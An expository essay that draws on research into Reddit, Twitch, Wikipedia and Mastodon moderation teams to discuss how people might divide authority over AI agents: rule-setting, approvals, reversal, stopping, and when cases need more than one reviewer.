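# What online community moderation teaches about dividing human authority over AI agents

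## What do moderators and overseers of AI agents have in common?

Content moderation is the work of deciding what people may post in a shared online space and who may take part. Companies such as Facebook pay contractors to do much of this work. On Reddit, Twitch and Wikipedia, community members do most of it. On these sites, a moderator is a person, usually a volunteer, with the power to remove posts and exclude members. The role is older than the web. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016) traces it to librarians who looked after local message boards in Berkeley in the 1970s.

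An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code or sending messages. An overseer is a person responsible for watching, approving, correcting or stopping AI agents. Like volunteer moderators, overseers are few compared with the actors they are responsible for, because agents work fast and one person can start many of them. Organisations that use agents therefore have to decide which overseers may do what, and who may overrule or replace whom.

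### What a moderator does in a day

Reddit is a collection of communities, or subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and moderators. In 2015 Matias counted about 52,000 active subreddits and nearly 150,000 moderator positions, though some people held several. In its transparency report for the second half of 2025, Reddit said that moderators and the software they run removed over 81 million posts and comments.

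Moderating an online community seems to involve much more than deleting posts and comments. Most members notice only the deletions, and for a long time researchers saw little else. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) draws on private logs supplied by moderators of 126 subreddits, in which Reddit records every action a moderator takes with its built-in tools. Bots, which are programs that act through their own accounts and usually follow fixed rules, took 73% of the logged actions. On an average day, the human moderators removed about 2,300 posts and comments and approved nearly 2,200. They also attached or changed some 800 labels on posts, and banned members or lifted bans 220 times. The sample leans towards communities that were willing to share their logs, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

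Approvals are so common because of how cases reach moderators. Few moderators could read everything in a large community, so they work from the moderation queue, a list of reported or flagged items awaiting a decision. An item can enter the queue because a member reported it, because Reddit's spam detection caught it, or because it matched a pattern, such as a banned phrase, in Automoderator, a filter that each subreddit's moderators set up themselves.

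Suppose a newcomer posts a link to a site that spammers often use. The filter places the post in the queue before anyone sees it. A moderator perhaps checks what else the newcomer has written, then either approves the post or confirms the removal. If nobody looks, a harmless post stays hidden, and the rest of the community never learns that it existed.

*Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about this routine, and all but four used the queue. Some treat it as a checklist to clear. One respondent's queue usually held under 150 items and took less than ten minutes to clear; 150 items in ten minutes is about four seconds each. Another compared the job to firefighting, where you look for clusters of alarms first, because a cluster probably means a bigger fire, and come back to the small ones later. Most said they regularly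 leave the queue to read the surrounding conversation or a member's history, because the item alone is often not enough to decide.

Moderators vary in their hours as well as their methods. Forty-three respondents spent one to five hours a week on moderation, and fourteen spent more than twenty. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan found the subreddits they studied through people who post in forums about moderating, so their respondents are probably keener than most moderators.

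### Volunteers and paid reviewers

Facebook and TikTok use a centralised model in which software flags posts on a very large scale and contracted reviewers apply one set of standards to the whole platform. These reviewers have training and written instructions. Volunteer moderators mostly have neither, as Cai and Wohn (2022) point out in *Coordination and Collaboration*, a study of Twitch, so they have to work out much more for themselves. Volunteers also write many of the rules they apply, and they can propose changing a rule they think is foolish, whereas a contractor applies it anyway.

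The case for volunteer moderators is that they know their communities. Seering (2020) argues in *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation* that a large platform cannot realistically examine each post closely enough to account for local and cultural context. A joke among regulars in one subreddit may be harassment in another, and the people who read that subreddit every day are best placed to tell.

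In practice the two systems are layered. In a report required by California law for the last quarter of 2023, Reddit explained that moderators make and enforce the rules of their own communities, while platform staff, who rank above all volunteer moderators, enforce a content policy for the whole site. (Reddit calls these employees "admins", but Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers.) Reddit also reported that, among items users or software had flagged as possibly hateful, community moderators were the first to remove about 442,000 and staff working by hand were the first to remove about 33,000. Automated systems, some run by Reddit and some controlled by moderators, accounted for more than half a million others.

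Money explains part of this. Matias cites a 2014 price of 4 to 25 US cents per comment for professional moderation, which few large sites could pay for everything their users write. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Fortune (2026) that volunteer moderators are "not on our payroll, and they don't want to be". By relying on volunteers, the company gives up command over them, since it has no wages to withhold. In July 2015 moderators shut down more than 2,200 subreddits in protest at how Reddit had treated them, and the company conceded to their demands within hours.

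### Who appoints moderators

On Reddit, a subreddit's first moderator is usually the person who created it, and the current moderators then appoint new ones. Matias found that their methods vary widely. One moderator got the position from a school friend who needed help. One popular subreddit received 600 applications, shortlisted 60 people for interviews and chose from those. Some communities hold elections, using voting systems they made themselves because Reddit provides none. In one such subreddit, for a minority group, a moderator had one vote like every other member, though the moderators still screened the candidates to exclude bigots. Reddit's software doesn't require elections, so they happen because the sitting moderators allow them.

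Removal follows a stricter pattern based on seniority. Moderators rank in the order of their appointment, and those with power over the team can remove anyone who joined after them. If Ana founds a subreddit and appoints Ben, who later appoints Chloe, then Ana can remove both, Ben can remove only Chloe, and Chloe can remove neither. Ana, who ranks highest, is the head moderator. According to The Verge's *Reddit is trying to calm moderator fears*, a Reddit employee told moderators in 2023 that only platform staff can remove a head moderator.

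A reasonable argument for this order is that it prevents a new recruit from expelling the people who built the community and leaves only one moderator who could wreck a subreddit unchecked. But one is enough to do that damage. Bennett (2025) reported in *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama* that a single moderator of the subreddit r/Art removed all the others in late 2025.

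Twitch concentrates the power of appointment further. On this live video site, one person, the streamer, broadcasts while viewers write in a chat. The streamer appoints the chat's moderators, often from among friends and active viewers, and can dismiss any of them. Some channels have a head moderator, but many have no ranks below the streamer.

On Wikipedia, by contrast, the community chooses administrators, and being one, even for many years, doesn't give anyone the right to dismiss another. Administrators are volunteers who can block users and delete pages, and English Wikipedia has about 800 of them. Each candidate goes through a public discussion that is in effect a vote. Candidates with more than 75% support normally succeed, and those with less than 65% fail. Bureaucrats, a separate group of volunteers who also need the community's approval, decide the cases in between. They also have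 the technical means to grant and withdraw an administrator's tools. Complaints of misconduct can go to the Arbitration Committee, a panel that the editors elect.

### What an overseer of AI agents does

The bots in Li and colleagues' logs mostly follow fixed rules: if a post contains this phrase, remove it. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and for that reason its next action is harder to predict. (Reddit's site rules now cover both with the word "app", and require apps to register and identify themselves.)

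In a common case, a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent reads files, edits a few lines and reruns the test without needing approval. Then the disk fills up, and the agent issues a command to delete a folder of what look like temporary files. Someone has configured the software to hold deletion commands, so it shows the command to the programmer and waits for a yes or a no.

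This resembles a moderation queue, where a rule flags one action among many and a person must judge it with too little context. The command does not show whether the folder is really temporary. A careful programmer will check, much as a moderator leaves the queue to read the rest of the conversation. A hurried programmer will press yes, especially after forty harmless requests that morning, a problem known as approval fatigue.

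Answering the agent's request is only one part of oversight. Somebody decided beforehand that deletions need permission but edits do not. Somebody may also read the agent's log afterwards, restore the folder from a backup if the answer was wrong, or cut off the agent's access. In a small firm, one programmer may do all of this. In a larger one, the work may be divided among people in different departments who have never met.

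### Six powers that people can hold separately

Authority over AI agents, like authority over an online community, divides into six powers. The questions "Who is in charge of the agents?" and "Who runs this subreddit?" are therefore too coarse.

| Power | In an online community | Over AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Moderators write the community's rules and the patterns for its filter | A security team lists the commands that need permission |
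| Deciding single cases | A moderator approves or removes one post | A programmer allows or refuses one deletion |
| Watching | A moderator follows the chat, the queue or the log | An overseer follows the agent's work or reads its log |
| Reversing | A moderator restores a post that a bot or a colleague removed | An engineer restores the folder from a backup |
| Stopping | A moderator locks a discussion or bans a member | An overseer halts the agent or withdraws its access |
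| Appointing and removing | A streamer picks the chat's moderators; Wikipedia's editors vote on administrators | A manager decides who may hold the other five powers |

Together these powers make up oversight authority, and moderators use some of them far more often than others. In Li and colleagues' logs of 126 subreddits, human moderators made more than 4,000 decisions a day to approve or remove something. They edited a subreddit's formal list of rules three times a day across all the subreddits, or about once every six weeks in each. This undercounts rule-making somewhat, since communities also keep guidance on wiki pages. An overloaded team needs more people to decide single cases, but that is no reason to give all of them a say over the rules, let alone over who belongs to the team. According to Matias, some large subreddits already start newcomers with few powers and add more as the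 newcomers show what they can do.

Different people can hold different powers over a Twitch channel. The moderators Cai and Wohn interviewed worked with the streamer on their channel's rules, but only the streamer could appoint and remove moderators. Such a channel can't be classed simply as run by a team or by one person. The streamer's power of removal also limits the moderators' say over the rules, because a moderator who argues too hard over one can quickly be removed. Similarly, if any of five engineers at a company may halt an agent but one manager chooses the five, the manager's power could limit theirs.

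Moderation can also fail because nobody holds a necessary power. Seering describes CommuniTree, a message board that opened near San Francisco in 1978. Its designers opposed censorship, so they built it without a way for operators to filter incoming messages and made it difficult to remove them afterwards. Any user, meanwhile, could reach commands that controlled the host computer. This worked while the users were like-minded hobbyists. After 1982, when Apple began supplying computers to schools, teenagers found the board and filled its disk with obscenities. The operators had no practical way to deal with individual messages, so they wiped the entire system almost daily, and within months the board was defunct. An overseer who can shut down every AI agent at once but cannot block an individual command is in a similar position.

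Stories like this one are the reason to make the comparison. Organisations have had little time to learn how to divide authority over AI agents. Online communities have spent more than forty years dividing the same six powers in different ways, often under attack from the people they were trying to govern. Researchers can consult their logs, their rulebooks and many aggrieved former moderators. The comparison has limits, most obviously that an AI agent, unlike a human forum member, is a program that its operators can copy, alter or switch off. How much those limits matter depends on which findings one wants to apply to AI agents, so the discussion of limits comes after the evidence.

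## Does a team moderate better than one person?

A team probably moderates better than one person, at least in a busy community, but nobody seems to have directly compared how well similar communities run with one moderator and with several. Researchers who study teams tend to exclude lone moderators. When Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed Reddit moderators about the queue, they invited only subreddits with at least two human moderators. Kissane and Kazemi (2024) interviewed people from 11 teams that run servers on Mastodon, a social network made up of independent sites, and also excluded servers with only one person in charge. One of the 40 Twitch moderators whom Cai and Wohn interviewed said that small streamers can handle their own chat, but nobody seems to have compared their channels with ones that have a team.

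The closest thing to a comparison comes from Pleroma, a program similar to Mastodon. Each Pleroma server has its own members, who can also talk to people on other servers, and an operator who runs it. Pleroma calls operators administrators, but they aren't elected as Wikipedia's are. *Will Admins Cope?* (Anaobi, Raman and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,740 of these servers over ten months. Of the servers that named their operators, 71.6% had only one. Operators can appoint dedicated moderators, but few do. Among servers without moderators, 70% had taken no action against any other server, such as cutting off contact with one known for hate speech, compared with 38% of servers with moderators. Servers with moderators also acted slightly sooner, on average 103 days after first contact instead of 111.

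Anaobi and colleagues report no adjustment for server size, so this finding is weaker evidence for teams than it looks. A server with more traffic has more contact with outsiders, which gives it more reasons to block some of them and more work to delegate. A longer list of blocked servers also isn't necessarily a sign of better moderation. Servers that gained operators during the study blocked others more often, but other servers also imposed four times as many restrictions on them. The servers that gained operators may have been more active, or they may have behaved worse towards other servers.

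### What members say about their moderators

A much larger body of evidence concerns what members think of moderators. In *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) gathered 1.89 million posts and comments about moderators from 8,477 subreddits, dated January 2020 to June 2021. They began with all posts and comments by ordinary members that contained a word such as "mods" or "moderator". They then used one language model to discard most of the irrelevant ones, such as those about video game "mods" (modifications), and a second to sort the rest into positive, neutral and negative.

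The second model had to judge the writer's attitude to the moderators of that subreddit, which can differ from the mood of the comment. For example, somebody who is furious about spam may be grateful to the people removing it. The model was right on 72.4% of 500 items that two people had labelled and discussed until they agreed, compared with 89% for human labellers and 27% for random guessing, so more than a quarter of its labels are probably wrong. Errors spread evenly across communities would mostly make those communities look more alike than they are. The errors could also create differences that do not exist if the model misreads, say, sarcastic comments in meme subreddits more often than earnest ones in gardening subreddits.

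Redditors complain about moderators far more than they praise them. The model found about 747,000 negative items and 175,000 positive ones. The balance varied with workload, which Weld and colleagues measured as a subreddit's daily posts and comments per moderator. Praise and criticism were about equal in subreddits with fewer than five daily posts and comments per moderator. The positive share of talk about moderators in these subreddits was 2.5 times the share in subreddits with more than 100.

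However, communities with light workloads also tend to be small, and members of small subreddits speak better of their moderators anyway. To adjust for this, the researchers weighted each community by one divided by the estimated probability that a community like it would have the workload it had. If subreddits of a certain size and topic have a one in ten chance of a light workload, each of them that does have a light workload counts ten times. Ideally, the weighted groups then resemble each other in size, topic and everything else the researchers recorded, and differ only in workload.

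The weighting did not fully balance the busiest group of subreddits, which still had 0.48 standard deviations more content than average, nearly twice the 0.25 that Weld and colleagues treat as acceptable. This is partly because workload is content divided by moderators, so it can't vary if both are held fixed. The remaining difference in size matters because the positive share in subreddits with under ten items a day was about six times that in subreddits with over 10,000. Weld and colleagues infer that confounding is moderate at best because the weighting changed their results little, but that inference isn't justified when the weighting leaves size unbalanced. Some of the 2.5-fold difference is probably due to community size.

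Even if workload explained the whole difference, the comparison would not isolate the effect of team size, because workload also depends on traffic. One moderator in a subreddit with four comments a day belongs to the group with the lightest workload, while twenty moderators in a subreddit with 4,000 comments a day have 200 each and belong to the heaviest. The comparison supports having enough moderators for the traffic, and in a quiet subreddit one may be enough.

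It is unclear how many moderators a busier community needs. Many of the Mastodon teams that Kissane and Kazemi interviewed had more than one moderator per 1,000 members, and the most thinly staffed had about one per 1,800. Kissane and Kazemi estimate that Facebook and Instagram had about one per 250,000 active users in 2020. But they deliberately chose Mastodon servers that take moderation seriously, and only teams with time to spare could give interviews. The Mastodon ratios therefore show how conscientious volunteer teams are staffed, which may be more or less than a community needs.

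### What happens when a team grows by one

Weld and colleagues also compared talk about moderators in the four weeks before and the four weeks after a subreddit appointed a new one. On average, the positive share rose and the negative share fell. The improvement was much larger in teams with fewer than four moderators than in bigger ones, and in teams of more than 15 it was indistinguishable from zero. Inexperience among the newcomers is unlikely to explain why large teams gained so little, since 94% of the people who joined teams of more than 100 had at least two years' experience of moderating, while 74% of those who joined teams of under ten had none.

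The choice of person made a difference too. The positive share rose by 2.5 percentage points when the new moderator had been active in the subreddit and elsewhere on Reddit before being appointed and kept posting in the subreddit afterwards. It fell by half a point when the new moderator did none of these things. When moderators were recruited publicly, by advertisement or election, praise rose by 2.7 points and criticism by 3.0.

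This is the best available evidence that a small team benefits from another moderator, although the "fewer than four" category does not distinguish adding a second moderator from adding a third. The evidence is weakened because moderators don't recruit at random times. If they recruit when complaints are at their worst, complaints will probably fall afterwards whether or not the newcomer does anything. The comparison between active and inactive newcomers suffers less from this problem, since both kinds joined teams that were recruiting.

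Members' opinion is an imperfect measure of good moderation because members see only part of the work. Li and colleagues studied the private moderation logs of a set of subreddits. In half of them, at least 43% of human moderators' actions, such as approving a post or banning another member, were practically invisible to everyone but the moderators. A member may therefore blame moderators for removing a joke without knowing that they also banned someone who was about to send that member a threat.

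Members' opinions of their moderators also reflect what the members want, not only how well the moderators do their job. Outside news communities, subreddits that removed more content drew more criticism of their moderators. In news communities, those that removed 2% to 3% of content drew less criticism than those that removed under 1%. Removing rule-breaking posts is unlikely to be good moderation in a news forum and bad moderation everywhere else. Similarly, members of a conspiracy-theory subreddit may strongly approve of moderators who ban everyone who doubts the theory.

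Finally, moderators can delete criticism of themselves before researchers count it. Weld and colleagues checked this in 100 subreddits and found that, on average, one removed item mentioned the moderators for every 102 that did not. Such removals were rare, but posts that mention moderators are also rare, so they could still be removed at a higher rate than other posts.

### How unevenly teams share the work

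Weld and colleagues calculated workloads by dividing a subreddit's content evenly among all the moderators on its public list. They acknowledged that real teams probably don't share the work equally. Based on the private logs, most large teams appear to share it very unequally.

Li and colleagues calculated the Gini index, a measure of inequality, for the 36 subreddits in their sample with ten or more human moderators. The index is 0 if everyone does the same amount of work and approaches 1 if one person in a large group does everything. To calculate it, you add up the differences in the amount of work between every pair of people, then divide by the number of people times the total work.

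Suppose five moderators take 100 actions between them. If each takes 20, there are no differences and the index is 0. If they take 70, 15, 10, 5 and 0, the differences between the ten possible pairs add up to 300. Dividing 300 by 500 (five people times 100 actions) gives an index of 0.6. If one moderator takes all 100 actions, the index is 0.8, the highest possible for a group of five.

Across the 36 subreddits, the index ranged from 0.47 to 0.90, with a median of 0.74. A team of ten would score 0.74 if five moderators took 55%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the actions and the other five took none. In one news subreddit, a single moderator did 72% of the work.

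The logs may understate how much some moderators do. They omit replies to members' private messages and discussions among the moderators, so someone who spends every evening answering appeals could appear to do nothing. A moderator who adds a pattern to a bot's filter may also appear in the log only once, even if the filter then removes thousands of posts. All but eight of the 126 subreddits used bots to remove content, so even a lone moderator usually has automated help.

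Still, a list of moderators doesn't show how they divide the work. If one of ten listed moderators does 72% of it, a calculation that assumes equal shares gives that person about a seventh of their true load. Anyone judging the team by its list would think it safely staffed, but it would be badly short-handed whenever that moderator was away. A company that names ten people who may halt its AI agents has the same problem, since the list doesn't show whether more than one of them ever looks at what the agents are doing.

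The quieter members of a team may still be useful because they can step in. One 18-year-old Twitch moderator told Cai and Wohn about being the only moderator in a chat at three in the morning and having to wait for another to arrive before going to bed. Large channels recruit across time zones to prevent this. One interviewee described channels that take three moderators from each of California, New York and Europe to have two present at any time. Extra people also help when a channel suddenly gains viewers, as happens when Twitch features it on the front page. One moderator wanted at least three or four colleagues in the chat for those occasions.

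### What extra moderators cost

Ten moderators clear a queue less than ten times as fast as one. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) used a simulation to see why, since observing real moderators would have required intrusive tracking software. 100 reports wait in a queue, and each takes five units of time to review. Every moderator sees the same list in the same order. A free moderator picks the first unfinished report with a probability of 60%, and otherwise picks the second. This rule comes from research on search engines, whose users mostly look at the top two results. Two moderators who pick the same report both work on it until one finishes, and the other's effort is wasted.

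Ten moderators who never overlapped would finish in 50 units of time, but in the simulation they took 208 on average. A lone moderator would have needed 500, so the team was still more than twice as fast, but it used about 2,080 units of labour to do 500 units of work. Each moderator opened about 60 reports and finished ten. Going from two moderators to ten cut the time by only 35%, compared with 80% if there had been no overlaps.

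Bajpai and Chandrasekharan stress that their simulation is not a realistic picture of Reddit. The simulated moderators all work at once and never take a break, no new reports arrive, and nobody scrolls down to the third item. Real moderators seem to work on the same report as a colleague much less often. In the later survey, about three-quarters of respondents had done so at some point, but most of them called it rare or occasional. Many of those who frequently had the problem belonged to large teams in large subreddits, and one found it especially annoying because the queue almost always had a backlog. Some moderators avoid duplicating their colleagues' work by starting from the middle or the far end of the list.

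The simulation is more useful for showing why moderators duplicate each other's work. When Bajpai and Chandrasekharan gave each simulated moderator the reports in a different random order, the work took only 11% longer than the ideal. Marking reports that somebody had already opened also helped, and it eliminated the duplication if every moderator heeded the marker. Most of the duplication therefore came from showing everyone the same list in the same order, which software can easily change.

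Teamwork also creates work that is harder to remove with software. Cai and Wohn's interviewees kept a private chat open beside the stream, told each other when they would be away, maintained shared lists of troublemakers and worked out who could attend big events. One tried to hold a meeting every two weeks. Some of this effort is worthwhile, because a moderator who missed Tuesday's stream can look up who caused trouble, but a streamer who moderates alone doesn't need it. Cai and Wohn did not measure how many hours this coordination took. Disagreements over decisions and arguments between colleagues add to the work.

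A less visible drawback is that people may feel less obliged to deal with a problem when others could do it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Many of the Twitch moderators said that once two or three of them were active in the chat, they would turn to something of their own. In the Reddit survey, some moderators admitted to leaving reports they were unsure about for others. Some left a note for their colleagues, while others didn't mention telling anyone.

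Either habit can be sensible. A slow chat doesn't need three people watching it, and a difficult report may well deserve a more experienced moderator. The danger is that everyone assumes somebody else is watching. Suppose a lone moderator deals with 90% of difficult reports, knowing that nobody else will. If the team grows to three and each of them independently takes on only half of the difficult reports, the chance that all three skip a particular report is one in eight. The team then deals with 87.5% of them, slightly fewer than one person did alone.

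Those numbers are invented, and neither study counted the reports that everyone skipped. Widespread diffusion of responsibility could explain the lopsided workloads in Li and colleagues' logs, but so could differences in how much free time volunteers had.

### One person on duty

A single moderator is appealing because responsibility is always clear. If a report sits unread for a week, everyone, including the moderator, knows who neglected it. When there are few reports, relying on one person has little downside, because that person can read them all and would spend longer briefing a colleague than doing the work.

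A single person can also settle arguments. Kissane and Kazemi write that the most common way to run an open-source software project is probably to give one person the final say on everything, a role programmers half-jokingly call "benevolent dictator for life". After interviewing teams that run Mastodon servers, they did not conclude that complex governance is better than simple governance, though they observe that overwork often causes servers like these to collapse.

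Something similar happens on Twitch, where fourteen of Cai and Wohn's interviewees said the streamer had set the channel's rules. Where a channel has a head moderator, the other moderators know whom to ask. One head moderator found no written guidelines when they joined and later wrote a full set for the team.

However, one person can be accountable while the others stay involved. One Twitch moderator usually takes the lead, watching the chat continuously while the others glance at it now and then. Before leaving, the lead asks one of them to take over. The head moderator who wrote the guidelines gave a colleague the extra permissions needed to act as a substitute. On Reddit, one survey respondent pointed out that moderators can see when a colleague is already working through the queue, and that a second person generally isn't needed.

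In all three cases, one person is responsible at a given moment and others are available. This seems better than a lone moderator or a crowd with equal duties, because it provides cover at night without leading everyone to open the same report or assume that someone else has. Nobody has tested this arrangement against the alternatives, and it depends on the handover. If the moderator on duty falls asleep without telling anyone, the chat is as unattended as it would be with a lone moderator, and it stays unattended for longer if the rest of the team believes somebody is there.

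A moderator can also be on duty without being in charge. The moderator watching a Twitch chat on Tuesday night decides individual cases, while the streamer keeps power over the rules and the team. A team can therefore put one person on duty at a time without giving anyone permanent power over the others. Such power has greater consequences as a community grows.

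## Which decisions need more than one reviewer?

When one moderator is on duty at a time, whether a post stays up can depend on who has the shift. One moderator might remove a sarcastic comment that another would leave up. Having several people judge every case would make the outcome depend less on who is on duty, but it would multiply the work, so a team needs a way to decide which cases deserve a second opinion.

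### How often moderators disagree

Moderators of the same community seem to disagree on between one in eight and one in four cases. The lower figure comes from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) asked four of the subreddit's 19 moderators to judge 134 old comments, with two moderators judging each.

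The exact rate is unclear. The researchers give 14% in their results and 16% in their discussion. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites the same audit but gives 16% in one place and 13% in another. With 134 comments in the sample, these figures differ by at most about four comments. The small sample is a bigger problem, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

The higher figure, 23% of 222 comments, comes from a 2019 audit of another large subreddit by Elizabeth Lucas and two co-authors, which Koshy and colleagues summarise. Even people who decide at random agree fairly often, so Lucas's team also calculated kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Their kappa was 0.46. Since the moderators agreed on 77% of the comments, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57%.

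In both audits, moderators disagreed even more often with their teams' actual decisions, 26% of the time on r/ChangeMyView and 28% in the other subreddit. Ordinary members of r/ChangeMyView who judged the same comments disagreed with the actual decisions 30% of the time, only slightly more often than the moderators. These rates may not hold for everyday moderation, though, because the researchers picked the r/ChangeMyView comments to cover unusual cases, such as comments that moderators had removed without any member reporting them.

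Most disagreements probably go unnoticed, since a moderator has little reason to reopen a colleague's case. Moderation logs record the ones that surface. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 mostly political or controversial subreddits that publish their logs. It counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposing actions on it. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case.

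The resemblance to the r/ChangeMyView figure is a coincidence, because many of the disputes were between a person and a bot. Alipour and colleagues attribute 46% of the disputed actions to cases that involved a bot, but they also report that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human. These two figures are difficult to reconcile, so it is hard to tell how many disputes were between a person and a bot.

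The subject of the disputes is clearer. Trolling, where a moderator has to guess whether somebody is sincere, made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Spam and badly formatted posts were more common among the undisputed cases, and a moderator can see that a post is just a bare link without judging the poster's motives.

When one human moderator reversed another, the moderator who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced peers. Rank could explain the gap equally well, because a senior moderator on Reddit can often remove a junior one, and a junior who values the position may hesitate to overrule a senior. The gap is also small for a sample in which some moderators had joined in 2012.

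### What a majority vote adds

Suppose a case has a right answer, and each of three reviewers independently finds it 80% of the time. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Exactly two are right in another 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong). A panel that decides by majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases and makes about half as many mistakes as a single reviewer.

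Now suppose that in half the cases all three reviewers share one judgement. In those cases the panel is no more accurate than a single reviewer, so it is right 80% of the time. In the other half it is still right 89.6% of the time, which gives 84.8% overall. The team does three reviews but gets only half the gain in accuracy that independent reviewers would give, and it would get none if the reviewers always shared one judgement.

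Reviewers may make the same judgement because they had the same training or because they see the same information. Three moderators who learned the job from the same person may all believe that a harmless slang word is an insult. Similarly, when the coding agent asked for permission to delete a folder of what looked like temporary files, three programmers who saw only the command would have known no more than one, and a misleading folder name would have misled all three. Having one programmer open the folder would have been a better check than adding more reviewers who saw only the command.

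Seeing other people's votes also makes reviewers less independent, because it is easier to go along with a colleague's decision than to reach the same one unprompted. Moderators on the technology news site Slashdot reviewed one another's past decisions and called 92% of them fair, according to earlier research that Koshy and colleagues cite. This is a higher rate of agreement than in either Reddit audit, but the comparison is only suggestive because the sites and the questions were different.

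Voting can make a decision worse. If a case is so deceptive that each independent reviewer has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of a three-person panel will be right just 35% of the time. Adding reviewers helps only when each one is more likely to be right than wrong.

A team can call a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, since the third cannot change the outcome if they agree. Two independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time agree in 68% of cases. Calling the third only to break ties therefore takes an average of 2.32 reviews per case and leads to exactly the same decisions as always calling three.

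A low rate of disagreement doesn't show that reviewers are accurate, because they may be making the same mistakes. Suppose reviewers are each right 80% of the time and share one judgement in half of cases. They would disagree with each other in 16% of cases, as would independent reviewers who are each right 91% of the time. A panel of three drawn from the first group would be right 84.8% of the time, compared with nearly 98% for the second. The moderators' decisions in the r/ChangeMyView audit are consistent with either, so we can't tell from the audit how much those moderators would gain from voting.

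### How Venire chooses cases for a panel

Koshy and colleagues designed Venire, an addition to Reddit's moderation queue, to get most of the consistency of panel review while sending only some cases to a panel. They first train a language model on a subreddit's moderation log, which records each comment, the moderator who handled it, and the decision. The model learns to predict how a particular moderator would rule on a particular comment, even though only one moderator has judged each comment in a typical log.

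For each new case, the model predicts how every member of the team would vote. If it predicts that six out of ten moderators would remove a comment and four would approve it, two predicted votes drawn at random with replacement have a 48% chance of differing (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

The moderator who opens the case can look at the model's predictions, and then either decides the case alone or starts a panel. If the moderator chooses to decide alone, a pop-up recommends a panel when the model predicts that no decision would win the support of 70% of the team, or that at least 80% of the team would disagree with this moderator.

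A panel case stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see how the others voted until they have cast their own vote. This protects some of the independence that makes a vote useful, but not all of it, because every moderator can look at the same predictions.

Before building the system, Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight Reddit moderators. Six considered consistency desirable, and five liked the idea of a built-in channel for second opinions, which they otherwise sought in private chats. On r/ChangeMyView, two moderators already had to approve certain removals. The objections were mostly practical, with five moderators raising the workload and three the delay. One of them said that an answer hardly matters if it takes three days, because the post is gone by then. Another suggested letting one moderator act at once and using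 the panel for appeals, which seems sensible for posts, since a team can restore them. One interviewee, who had a full-time job and a child, agreed with the other moderator often enough to doubt that building consensus was worth the trouble.

The second study was a pair of simulations using comments that several people had already judged. For each comment, the researchers drew one person's judgement at random as the first decision. If the comment went to a panel, they drew a second judgement, and a third only if the first two differed. They then checked how often the outcome matched the majority of all the judgements of that comment.

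One dataset contained about 108,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each rated for toxicity by five people. Sending about a third of the comments to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending them all. The other dataset was closer to real moderation. Paid participants applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness to comments from its logs, and the model had only 3,280 judgements to learn from, one per comment. About 60% of these comments had to go to panels for a comparable result. Predicting which comments would divide people was hard. The model was right 62% of the time, and so were the human participants when the researchers paid them to guess.

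The table shows how much review work this would take for 100 cases with panels of three. The lower total applies if the first two reviewers always agree, and the higher one if a third is always needed.

| Cases sent to a panel | Fewest reviews | Most reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| A third | 133 | 167 |
| 60% | 160 | 220 |
| All | 200 | 300 |

Selective panels would therefore take at most 167 or 220 reviews instead of 300. That is a substantial reduction for a team that would otherwise send every case to a panel, but hardly any team does. Compared with having one person review each case, even the option with fewer reviews adds between a third and two-thirds to the total, which is a lot to ask of moderators who are already too few for the amount of content they handle.

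In the simulations, panels improved consistency most when they reviewed comments where the first reviewer's decision differed from the predicted majority view. Sending panels the comments with the highest predicted disagreement did little for consistency.

A second opinion is most useful when the first reviewer disagrees with most of the team. If 90% of a team would remove a comment and the first reviewer has approved it, the next two reviewers will both vote to remove it, overturning the decision, 81% of the time. Extra reviews make almost no difference when only 55% of the team would remove the comment, because a moderator picked at random sides with the majority 55% of the time and a panel of three does so 57% of the time. When a team is that evenly split, its members would probably do better to discuss the rule than to vote on one comment after another.

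In the third study, six moderators from other subreddits pretended to be new recruits to r/ChangeMyView and spent about 20 minutes working through real comments with Venire while thinking aloud. All six started panels when they were unsure. One also started them to guard against political bias, after noticing a reluctance to remove comments by people they disagreed with. Another liked being able to act on every report, because even a weak opinion could count as one vote. If other moderators felt the same, panels might reduce the number of difficult reports that they all leave for someone else.

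Five of the six participants said the predictions influenced whether they started a panel, and three said the predictions did not affect whether they preferred to remove or approve a comment. Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that those three may be mistaken, since people can't always tell what has swayed them. Four participants also treated the model's agreement as a reason not to start a panel. Skipping the panel spares colleagues some work, but the model learned from the team's past decisions, so its predictions will tend to repeat any mistake that the whole team habitually makes.

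None of the three studies used Venire in a live community. They also don't show that panels make better decisions, because in the simulations the right answer was whichever one most raters preferred. If a team unanimously removed every complaint about its own conduct, that standard would count every removal as correct.

Moderators can be consistent without making good decisions, as r/ChangeMyView illustrates. Koshy and colleagues surveyed 798 members of the subreddit, who mostly supported its written rules but often disagreed with how moderators applied them. One rule requires direct replies to a post to challenge some aspect of the poster's view. Moderators removed 80% of the comments that members had reported under this rule, while respondents expected them to remove 39% and would themselves have removed slightly fewer. Making the moderators more consistent with one another could leave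 that gap just as wide.

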